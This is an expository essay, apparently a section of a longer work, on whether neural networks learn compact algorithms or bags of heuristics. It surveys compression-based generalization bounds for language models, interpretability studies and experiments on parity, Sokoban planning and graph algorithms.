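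AlphaZero learned from no human games, so the rules of chess, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the algorithm are simple to describe, although the resulting network is large. By the strict definition of Kolmogorov complexity, AlphaZero's weights are therefore among the rare strings with a short description. The same kind of description for a language model is much longer because it includes the training text, which can take up more space than the weights.

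This refutes the fourth view if we take "description" literally, but a recipe like this explains very little. To learn from it why AlphaZero gives up a pawn in some position, we would have to run thousands of processor-hours of training, and we would end up with the same weights that we couldn't read before. Finzi and colleagues argue that for an observer with limited computing power, the description of AlphaZero's algorithm and the result of running it are different things.

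Finzi and colleagues demonstrate the difference with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all change at once, step by step. A cell's new color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Those three cells have eight possible color combinations, so a complete rule takes 8 bits. They ran each of three rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

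| Rule | When a cell becomes black | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Its left neighbor is white | Nearly everything, very quickly |
| 30 | Exactly one is true: its left neighbor is black; the cell or its right neighbor is black | Nothing |
| 54 | Exactly one is true: the cell is black; at least one neighbor is black | More and more as training went on |

Under the cellular automaton rule 15, the pattern moves one place to the right and swaps its colors at each step, so after 48 steps it has its original colors and has moved 48 places. Rule 30 seems to have no such shortcut, even though its definition looks very much like rule 54's. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a rule's length about how hard it will be to describe the result in a usable way.

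### Understanding the training but not the network

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, conclude that for now people can understand the instructions for building and training a network, but not how the trained network works. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Students learn what those lines do, and engineers adapt them to other problems. Researchers can inspect all of the trained network's millions of weights and still be unable to explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

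Lillicrap and Kording think the difference lies in how far each task can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go seems to need so many rules that nobody knows the number, and a player who has mastered any small set of them can still improve a lot by learning the others. Recognizing objects is hard to compress because the world is full of arbitrary facts, which a system has to store in order to know them. For example, balloons can be rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones.

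Go and balloons seem to me different cases, though. A short program could in principle play perfect Go by trying every continuation to the end of the game and picking the best. It would never finish, so Go lacks a program that is both short and fast. But no amount of computing would reveal that clowns hold balloons. A network that stores millions of such facts might still use a short method to look them up and combine them, like the translator with a large vocabulary and a few rules of grammar.

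Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers may eventually find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. They say a useful one would let people write a powerful network without training it. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with small transformers. They asked AI agents to set the weights in code and banned all training.

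The agents did very well on 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as sorting and multiplication. Every network written by the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, got all 2,000 new test cases right, and the smallest accurate networks typically had fewer than 200 adjustable numbers. The network for greatest common divisors uses Euclid's subtraction method. At each step it replaces the numbers A and B with

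(|A − B|, min(A, B))

until the second number is zero. Three neurons carry out one step, and the network repeats them 1,000 times. The pair 999 and 1 needs exactly 1,000 steps, so this is enough for any numbers of up to three digits, but the network would fail on 2,000 and 1.

Language tasks were much harder, and the networks for them stayed at around 190,000 adjustable numbers. The best network for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative relies on 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive evidence after a word such as "not". On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the agent's networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

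Mehta and colleagues also had an agent describe each of the best networks in at most 200 words, then asked a fresh session of the agent to rebuild the network from the description alone. The rebuilt networks were perfect on the 13 algorithmic tasks and lost only about 1.4 percentage points on the language tasks. The small loss on the language tasks may not show that those networks have a short description, because the agent already knew English and could fill in word lists of its own. The rebuilt networks' predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals, compared with 0.51 for networks that the agent built without a description.

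These results fit Lillicrap and Kording's argument fairly well. Where people already know an algorithm, a short text is enough to specify a working network. The experiment doesn't show what training would have found on the same tasks.

### Wolfram's argument from irreducibility

In his August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram gives a more general reason to expect no short description. He argues from computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to go through all their steps. Wolfram thinks that even very simple programs often behave like this, and that training works by picking out complicated behavior that happens to give the right results. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of shaping bricks to fit.

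Wolfram's evidence comes mostly from what he calls rule arrays, which are much simpler than neural networks. Each position in a grid uses one of two simple rules. Training switches the rule at a random position and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. One task was to produce a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. Training found solutions easily, and different runs found different ones. Most of them had no mechanism that he could identify.

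However, this task also has a simple solution that random changes normally miss, which Wolfram built by putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place. In a similar task, he tested every possible change at each stage and made the best one, which is closer to gradient descent. Starting from a uniform grid, this procedure reached a solution by a slow but "mechanical" route. (It got stuck on a harder task, learning a mathematical function.) So at least some of the mess came from the way he searched, not from the problem. His training also had nothing like the weight decay that pushed the clock network toward its circles.

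Wolfram also worked out the smallest possible arrays for some logical functions, and these looked as random as the trained ones. The arrays he designed to be readable were larger. This result is more troubling for people who hope to understand networks by compressing them. Lillicrap and Kording say that understanding has so far required a compact description, but Wolfram's arrays suggest that a compact description may not be enough.

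Wolfram infers that his trained arrays are irreducible because they look complicated, but he doesn't prove it for any of them. He also says that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility" where shortcuts work. It is still an open question whether those pockets cover anything people want to know about a network.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Something can look complicated just because we are using the wrong tools. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in early home computers such as the Apple I. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation.

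The researchers first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. For 186 others, it stopped only one game. These transistors do basic jobs, such as adding binary digits, that one game happened to need and the others didn't, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

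Next, Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors followed the brightness closely, but none of the five examples in the paper had a direct role in setting it.

Other methods found real features of the chip. One picked up signals that matched the chip's internal clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Another detected that the registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, influence a part called the accumulator, but in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. No method revealed how the chip is organized, with one part decoding each instruction and others carrying it out.

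The 6502 microprocessor runs programs, so these methods can fail even when there is a clear structure to find. Large networks may therefore contain algorithms even if we can't read them.

The 6502 isn't evidence that language models contain similar structure, though, because a small team designed the chip in separate modules and nobody designed the inside of a language model. Jonas and Kording suggest that they could have looked for an adder if they had known the chip contained adders, and that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Nanda and colleagues had similar advantages with the clock network, but researchers who study a language model usually don't.

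The study should also make us more careful about positive findings. Its experiments seemed to reveal game-specific transistors and brightness detectors that didn't exist. Experiments on a network could just as easily suggest a rule that the network doesn't use.

A researcher can show that a particular network has a short description by producing one, but showing that it has none may be impossible because of a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose we could prove that a particular string has no description shorter than a million bits. We could then write a short program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that establishes this for any string, and prints that string. The program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof.

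Every consistent system of proof therefore has a limit beyond which it can't prove that any particular string is incompressible. According to Finzi and colleagues, this limit is often at most a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models hold terabytes of information. Supporters of the fourth view can prove that short descriptions are rare, and they can point to failed attempts to find one for a given network, but they can't prove that none exists.

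## Whether accuracy on new data shows a compact solution

Accuracy on new data rules out a table of the training answers, but whatever the network uses instead could still be very long. Supporters of the compact-algorithm view often treat such accuracy as a sign that a large network has a short description. Nobody can prove that it has none, but inferring a short description from accuracy would take a theorem, and the best-known theorems establish the converse, that short descriptions lead to accuracy.

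### Networks that memorize random labels

High accuracy on the training data alone doesn't show whether a network has learned any structure. For *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories and gave each training picture a random label, so two pictures of frogs could have different labels. A small version of the image network Inception learned all the random labels, but it scored 9.78% on new pictures, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network again got 100% of the training pictures right, and it got 86 to 89% of the new ones right.

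The network had more than enough capacity to memorize the training labels. A random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits to record, so the labels for all 50,000 training pictures take about 166,000 bits. With 1,649,402 weights, the network could have stored those labels almost ten times over, even at one bit per weight. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any set of labels for n examples of d numbers each.

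Only the run with true labels generalized, because only those labels had a pattern to find. Both runs used the same network and the same kind of training, so these don't explain the difference. Weight decay doesn't explain it either. Nanda and colleagues' network needed it to switch to using circles, but turning it off changed Inception's accuracy on new pictures by less than 0.3 percentage points.

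When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the network still fitted all of them, and its accuracy on new pictures fell gradually as the random share grew. One network can therefore combine a general method with many memorized exceptions, and its accuracy on new data doesn't show how many. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) showed that even when all the labels are random, the weights line up with the main ways in which the pictures vary, which can help when the network later trains on real labels.

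### A bound from description length

The simplest theorem linking length to accuracy starts with a network that someone chose before seeing any data. Testing it on m independent examples is like running an opinion poll. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than ε is at most

e^(−2mε²)

Training breaks the assumption, because it picks the network after looking at the examples, and among enough candidates some will fit by luck. So we need a margin wide enough to cover all the candidates at once. Before seeing the data, we fix a code that describes each possible network in some number of bits, K, with every description marking its own end. We then accept a total risk δ of being misled and give each network a share of it, δ × 2^(−K). For codes of this kind, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting each network's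 risk equal to its share gives

e^(−2mε²) = δ × 2^(−K)

Solving for ε, we get a bound that holds for every network at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound allows these gaps:

| Description length K | Largest gap between training and test error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 0.06 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.19 |
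| 1,000,000 bits | 0.59 |
| 10,000,000 bits | 1.86 |

The bound in the last row is uninformative, since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. The row above it is for a solution of a million bits, enough to store a yes-or-no answer for each of the million examples. Its bound is worse than the 0.5 we would get by flipping a coin, so it doesn't guarantee that memorizing the answers beats guessing on new data.

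In clock addition, the bound depends heavily on how the solution is described. With about 3,800 training sums, it guarantees that the 72-bit rule is wrong on at most about 8% of all sums. If Nanda and colleagues' network is described using one bit for each of its 200,000 weights, the bound on the gap between its error rates on the training sums and on all sums is above 4, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Yet the network is almost perfect and is known to use a fairly compact method. A useless bound may therefore only mean that nobody has found a short enough description of the network.

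"Short" also means short in a code we chose in advance. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that this kind of guarantee can come from having few candidates, however complicated each one is. Suppose we fill two huge networks with random weights before seeing the data and name them 0 and 1. Each has a one-bit description, and the bound allows a gap of only about 0.001 for either. Neither is likely to fit the data, but if one did, we could trust its accuracy even though it isn't simple in any ordinary sense.

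Counting a model's adjustable numbers is no safer a way to judge whether its solution is compact. The curves sin(αx) have only one such number, α, but Sterkenburg and colleagues note that they can fit labels with unlimited flexibility. To do so, α may need an enormous number of digits, which could store a whole table of labels.

### Bounds for language models

For years, bounds of this kind were too loose to be useful for language models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first useful ones by training networks in a compressed form. All the weights started at random values that a short seed could reproduce. Training changed only a much smaller set of numbers, which a fixed random mapping converted into changes across the network. The seed and those numbers, coarsely rounded, were enough to describe the trained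 network.

They measured prediction in bits per token, where lower is better. A token's score is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach the probability the model gave it, so guessing evenly among some 50,000 tokens scores 15.62 bits. For a network with 124 million weights, the guaranteed score was 12.12 bits or less, which is like guessing evenly among about 4,400 tokens. The guaranteed upper limit on its error rate in picking the exact next token was 96.41%.

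Compression also made the model much worse. It scored 10.53 bits on new text, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary network of the same size, and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. But the ordinary network's bound was 70.76, far worse than guessing. Larger compressed networks, with up to 849 million weights, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10, slightly better than the smallest compressed network's.

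These first bounds counted each document as a single example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted each token instead, using an inequality that lets later tokens depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion examples, the bound allowed much longer descriptions, so the researchers could use models that others had trained in the normal way, with the weights rounded to two bits each.

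| Model | Approximate size at two bits per weight | Bound, in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1.75 gigabytes | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 3.25 gigabytes | 4.52 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 17.5 gigabytes | 6.14 |
| Guessing | None | 14.97 |

A better bound doesn't mean that a model has learned more. Larger models predicted the text better, but the largest has the worst bound. Its description is ten times as long as the smallest model's, which raises the square root in the bound from about 0.06 to 0.20. The bound multiplies this square root by the range of possible losses, which is many bits wide.

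The guarantee also covers only other tokens that might have followed the passages in the data, not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the quantity they bound has a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. But they calculated that correlation across four sizes of GPT-2, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate well across them.

They also computed the same kind of bound for a table that records how often each token follows each other token. The bound was 10.5 bits, well below guessing and almost the same as the 10.49 bits that the 2023 compression method achieved under the new way of counting. This should worry anyone who hopes to find algorithms this way, because a table that only looks up counts can also have a meaningful bound.

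Tables that used more context had much worse bounds, because the number of counts to store grew so fast. The bound was 15.3 bits for a table that used the previous two tokens and 22.4 for one that used four. GPT-2's bound with four tokens of context was 7.9, so it must share information between contexts in a way that a table can't. Allowing it up to 1,024 tokens improved the bound only to 7.6. Most of the guarantee for GPT-2 therefore comes from very local patterns, which a large set of narrow rules could also capture.

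### Whether larger models are more compressible

A long description is less of a problem if the training data grows with the model. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. At that ratio, if each weight takes the same number of bits to describe, the number of description bits per token stays constant as models grow. Their inequality also uses the fact that the losses of better models vary less.

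For a typical model with three bits per weight, they estimated that the gap is at most about 2.6 bits per token. Adding the training loss of around 2.9 bits gives a total of about 5.5, compared with 15.6 for guessing. They then evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, with weights rounded to four bits, and found that it improved as the models grew.

They also used the loss during training to estimate how much information training puts into the weights, without examining the weights themselves. For each new piece of data, they took the number of bits the model needed to predict it when training reached it and subtracted the number the finished model would need. The sum of these differences over all the data is the estimate.

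This estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large would hold only about twice as much information. For every Pythia model measured, the estimate was higher than the plain count of four bits per weight. If the trend continues, the estimate would fall below that count at 20 to 30 billion weights, and the gap would widen in larger models. That is beyond the largest Pythia model, so the saving is still an extrapolation. The researchers add that their argument doesn't explain why the models absorb so little.

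### Data that comes from a short program

The case for compact solutions is much stronger, at least in theory, if a short program produced the data. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) defines a simple programming language with variables, loops and basic arithmetic, and shows how to turn any program in it into a neural network. Each variable becomes a neuron, and each statement becomes one or more layers. A loop becomes many copies of the same layers, which can be described briefly by listing the layers once and saying that they repeat.

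They then considered the network with the shortest description among all those that fit n training examples perfectly. On average, its chance of being wrong on a new example is at most a constant times

L³V² ln B / n

where L is the number of statements in the program, V the number of variables and B the largest value a variable can take. One of their examples is deciding whether a number between 1 and N is prime. The error there is of order (ln N)/n, so moving from numbers below a million to numbers below a billion requires only about 50% more examples for the same accuracy. Nobody has to tell the network what a prime is.

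The constants are large, however. The prime-testing program has at least seven statements and eight variables, so L³V² is above 20,000. The network has a short description, as "try every divisor" does, but it is far too big to build. The program has two nested loops that can each run up to N times, so for numbers up to a billion the construction needs more than 10^18 copies of the inner layers.

A bigger difficulty is that the theorem concerns the shortest network that fits the data, and gradient descent doesn't search for that network. The theorem therefore supports the compact-algorithm view only if ordinary training tends toward short solutions for some other reason. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes an alternative, the minimum description length principle, which minimizes the combined length of the model and the data encoded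 with its help.

### A bias toward simple functions

One possible reason is that random parameter settings often produce simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) tested this on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, one yes-or-no output and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. Seven inputs have 128 possible settings, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, functions from inputs to output. The network can express almost all of them.

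The researchers repeatedly gave the network random weights and recorded which function it computed. Some functions came up often, although the researchers would almost never have seen the same one twice if every function were equally likely. All of these frequent functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could considerably shorten their lists of 128 outputs. When the researchers trained a network on functions of different complexity, it made more mistakes on unseen inputs for the more complex functions.

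This bias exists before training, so gradient descent starts in a space where simple solutions take up a lot of room. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that the bias holds for a wide range of ways to choose the initial weights. But it still depends on how people set up the network, and it disappears in the chaotic limit, where the network magnifies tiny differences between inputs until every function is equally likely.

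Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such findings don't explain why simple functions should be right about new data, even if training tends to produce them. They know of no theorem that shows this for individual models without an extra assumption, such as that the world is simple, or that people collect and label data in ways that make it simple. An explanation is needed because a bias toward simple functions could not have helped with the random labels.

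Their criticism applies more to explanations of why networks generalize than to the bounds themselves. Once we have fixed a code, the bound holds for any process that produces the examples, provided they meet its sampling conditions. Researchers can check whether a short network fits the examples, but they can't predict that one will without an assumption about the data.

### Counting the bits a solution needs

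A network's description also gets shorter if its weights don't have to be exact. For example, if the output depends on two weights only through their product, 2 and 3 work as well as 1 and 6, so a description only has to specify the product. Large networks have many redundancies like this, so the number of weights can be a large overestimate of how much information a solution contains.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures this using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Without redundancy, λ is half the number of weights, so it would be 1 for two weights. In the example with the product, it is only ½.

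*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) used this theory to extend the minimum description length principle to neural networks, and proved that the local learning coefficient, λ, helps determine how many extra bits a suitable code needs. In the standard form of such results, the number of extra bits grows as λ times log₂ n for n examples. With a million examples, two independent weights would need about 20 extra bits, but two weights that affect the output only through their product would need about 10.

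This gives researchers a reason to measure a network's complexity by how much rounding it tolerates. This measure improves the count of bits but doesn't show what the bits do.

### Why compression doesn't identify an algorithm

In Othello, two very different solutions can both count as compressed. Each of the 1,036 arrangements that make a move legal takes about 12 bits to specify: six for the square, three for the direction and three for the length of the trapped line. The whole list therefore takes about 12,400 bits, while a program that generates it might take 500.

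If both fit a million training examples perfectly, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.07 for the list and 0.01 for the program. Both guarantees are useful, and both descriptions are much smaller than Othello-GPT's 25 million weights. Compressing a network to 12,400 bits would therefore not show whether it contained a thousand rules or just one.

Language models have far more room for narrow rules. If each rule takes 100 bits, the 17.5 gigabytes of the compressed LLaMA2-70B could hold 1.4 billion of them, and the model's generalization bound would still be far better than guessing. The arithmetic neurons described by Nikankin and colleagues would fit easily in that space.

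Identifying a network's algorithm also lets us predict where the network will fail. For example, if we know it uses the Pizza method on a single circle, we can predict that it will do poorly on numbers on opposite sides of the dial. We can't predict this from a bound, which limits only the average error. A network with a 1% error rate could be slightly unreliable everywhere or fail every time on a type of problem that makes up 1% of the data.

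Compression is better evidence against memorization. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random, and rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The networks stopped reproducing the random sequences much sooner than the structured ones. We would expect this if patterns take fewer bits than stored facts. But a bag of heuristics also captures patterns, so the result is evidence against a lookup table but doesn't show whether the networks learned heuristics or a compact algorithm.

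### Separating structure from noise

Description length has another weakness as a measure of what there is to learn, because it counts noise as well as structure. A million coin flips take a million bits to describe and teach us nothing. In their 2026 work, Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that separates the two for an observer with limited computing power. They consider every program that can predict the data within a given time limit, and choose the one that minimizes

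length of the program + expected bits needed to encode the data using its predictions

The length of the winning program, called the data's "epiplexity" (short for epistemic complexity), measures structure. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

The time limit matters for data such as pseudorandom numbers. A computer can stretch a secret seed of 256 bits into a million bits that look random. The Kolmogorov complexity of the result is small because a short program can reproduce it from the seed. But an observer who can't recover the seed in the time available has to treat nearly all the million bits as noise, and Finzi and colleagues proved that the epiplexity of such data is close to constant. Data from rule 30, the cellular automaton that language models couldn't learn, also had almost no epiplexity.

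Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method adds up the gaps between the loss at each point in training and the final loss, as in the work on Pythia. If the loss never falls, the estimate is zero. If it falls steadily from 10 bits to 2 over the first 100 examples and then stays flat, the estimate is 400 bits. If the same fall takes a million examples, the estimate is 4 million bits.

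A more rigorous method trains a second network on the outputs of the first and counts the bits needed to keep the two matched. It is two to ten times slower and usually gives a figure several times smaller, but both methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

The amount of learnable structure in data, called its epiplexity, can depend on the data's order. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games. In one version the moves came before the final position, so the network could work out the position by following the moves. In the other the position came first, and the network had to infer the moves that might have led to it. With enough computing power, the second version was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity, probably because the network had to learn more about how positions arise.

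If anything, however, high epiplexity suggests that a solution is not compact. Clock addition has very low epiplexity because one line of code covers it, while a task that needs thousands of separate rules would score much higher. The estimates also depend on what a particular network learned, so a network that learns thousands of rules where one would do can make the data look more complex than it is.

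Researchers have started to use the measure to choose training data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) estimates it during training, so that developers can favor the data from which a model is currently learning most. Finzi and colleagues warn, however, that a large amount of structure doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it.

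*Compositional Objectives* (2026) found a related problem with using such a measure as a training goal. It analyzed an approximation to epiplexity that a network can maximize directly. When the total strength of the network's internal signals is fixed, this goal favors spreading them more evenly across many directions, which doesn't necessarily make the structure they carry more useful.

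## Whether what a network learns can be reused on changed problems

A direct way to test whether a network has learned a reusable method is to change the problem, for example by using longer inputs, different rules or new tasks built from the same parts.

Failure on a changed problem is harder to interpret than success because it can have several causes. The clock network would fail on a clock with 127 hours because it stores positions only for the numbers 0 to 112, so it can't take 120 as an input. Its weights show that it has a method with a limited range. Another network might fail the same test because it memorized its answers and has no method. Or a network might have a suitable method that the test doesn't reveal, for example because the full answer is too long for it to output.

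### Parity on very long sequences

The task with the 20 switches can be extended to sequences of any length. A network reads 0s and 1s one at a time, and after each symbol it has to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies how recurrent networks learn this task. A recurrent network keeps a set of internal numbers and updates them after every symbol, using the same weights each time. Van Rossem and Saxe trained one with a single layer of 100 units on all 2,046 sequences of up to ten symbols.

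The trained network was also right on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. There are about 10^3010 sequences of exactly 10,000 symbols, so it can't have been looking up answers in a table. The task needs only a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", that switches state at every 1 and stays the same at every 0.

To see how the network reached this result, the researchers treated each distinct setting of its internal numbers as a state and recorded which symbol led from one state to another. Early in training, the states formed a branching tree with a separate state for every training sequence, which is in effect a lookup table. Around the time the network had learned all its training answers, the states began to merge. Eventually every symbol led back to an existing state, and after that the network handled sequences of all lengths.

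Nothing in the training rewarded success on long sequences. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by pointing out that similar internal numbers produce similar outputs. The sequences "0" and "11" both contain an even number of 1s, so whatever symbols follow, the right answers are the same for both. If the network gives the right output for one sequence, moving the other's internal numbers closer to those of the first improves the other's output. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states had the same future answers. The final machine still had more than two states, but removing the duplicates left exactly the two-state machine.

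Merging requires enough training data and small initial weights. The researchers trained many networks under different conditions and tested them on 30 sequences of 100 symbols. All the networks had learned the training set, but a sharp boundary separated the conditions where they did no better than guessing on the test from those where they were always right. The same design can therefore learn either a lookup table or an algorithm.

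Transformers do less well on parity than recurrent networks. They can handle somewhat longer sequences than those in training, but not arbitrarily long ones. A recurrent network can return to an earlier state and reuse what it does there, whereas a transformer cannot do this within a single pass.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It requires a network to plan ahead, whereas parity only requires it to remember one fact. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

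In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned Sokoban from rewards, on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. The network has no built-in model of what each move does and no outside search. It makes three internal passes before each move, and earlier work found that extra passes help it solve more puzzles. This suggests planning, but a large set of learned heuristics might produce the same behavior.

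The researchers trained probes to read two predictions for every square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 internal numbers for that square. The predictions together formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate with the extra passes.

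The researchers then tried to change the network's plan. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and adjusted the network's internal numbers to represent "never" on the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. An adjustment counted as a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. In the last layer, adjustments succeeded 98.8% of the time for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route. Adjustments of similar size based on untrained probes succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

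This is good evidence that the predictions guide the network's moves. The predictions also adapted to some changes in the game. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network forming plans on boards with extra boxes and targets, and on boards where walls appear or disappear during play. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the network copes with such changes.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Small sets of weights extend a planned route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative signals that travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over. If two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

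The researchers also tested the network's "path channels", the parts that hold these routes. Erasing the information 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 path channels, to match the number of other channels, still lowered it by 41.3%.

This network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. On much larger boards, its plans tended to fade before they reached the target. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. One level isn't much evidence, but it is a clear example of a method with a limited range. The network already had a procedure for extending a route, but the signal was too weak to carry it over long distances.

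This reuse is partly due to the network's design, which applies the same weights to every square, so a rule learned in one corner automatically works in the others. Othello-GPT didn't share weights across squares in this way, and its rule about the square A4 didn't transfer to the rest of the board.

### Learning algorithms on graphs

A network's design can allow an exact algorithm that training never finds. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *Mind The Gap* with graph neural networks. These networks work on graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. They keep a list of numbers for each point and update it with information from the points linked to it.

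They trained these networks on three standard algorithms. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbors of the starting point, then their neighbors, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path as far as possible, then backs up and tries another. Bellman–Ford finds the shortest routes when the links have different lengths. The training graphs had 4 to 16 points. On graphs of those sizes, the networks did well on all three algorithms, with about 99% accuracy for depth-first search, but their results diverged on larger graphs.

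| Algorithm | Accuracy on larger graphs | Accuracy after training without intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

Training data for such networks usually includes each algorithm's intermediate steps, to encourage the network to follow the same procedure. In this experiment, the networks did slightly better without those steps. Networks trained on the steps could predict only the early ones, so even the accurate networks were probably not following the textbook algorithm.

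Saldyt and Kambhampati also set some networks' weights directly, without training, so that the networks carried out breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford exactly. Their smallest Bellman–Ford network has about 500 weights and keeps four numbers for each point: its distance from the start, whether the search has reached it, the previous point on the route, and its own label. They had to change the standard design slightly so that it could add distances. When they then trained these networks, some drifted away from the correct solution.

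Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that gradient descent is best at finding algorithms whose steps can run in parallel. Breadth-first search can process a whole wave of points at once, while depth-first search must deal with the current point before choosing the next. To test two other explanations, they gave breadth-first search an artificially long record of steps, one neighbor at a time, and simplified the record for depth-first search. Breadth-first search still scored 92.9%, and depth-first search scored 11.7%. These results support their idea, although three algorithms are too few to establish a general rule.

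Later work shows that the failure on depth-first search isn't inevitable. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) proves that small networks can learn the instructions for a single point from a small training set. With high probability, copies of these networks can then run the complete algorithm without error. The proof covers all three algorithms, provided that the number of links per point and the numerical precision are limited. However, people have already divided the algorithm into local steps, and finding those steps may be the hardest part.

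*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar result for Bellman–Ford alone. That work showed that a graph network trained on a small dataset can run the algorithm on graphs of any size, provided that the network's loss includes an added penalty and training reduces that loss far enough.

A network's design affects how well its method works on changed problems. *The Structure Gap* (2026) compared several approaches to deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. An ordinary fully connected network could handle only graphs of the size it had trained on. A graph network did much better on other sizes but still made some errors, while exact breadth-first search made none. *The Structure Gap* also notes that a finite set of examples can't exclude rules that fit all of them but differ elsewhere.

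A proof can rule out errors on problems a network was never tested on. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, trained small networks to answer questions about family trees and graphs. A program then extracted a logical formula from each network and checked it against the correct definition. If the check succeeds, the network is right for every family tree or graph of the permitted kind, whatever its size. In the main experiment, 74 of 100 attempts on the primary tasks passed.

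Good test results were sometimes misleading, or at least incomplete. In ten attempts to learn the relation "sister", six networks made no errors on the test data, but the program could prove only one of them correct.

Hara and Watanabe also let later networks use earlier ones as components. For example, one network learned to tell whether a path of at most six links connects two points by combining two finished networks that did the same for paths of up to two and up to four links. Across six tasks that required reuse, 37 networks passed the check, and disabling any required component always increased errors, so the networks did rely on the earlier ones. But the researchers chose which components each network could use, and the checking program already had the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a network could find useful components on its own.

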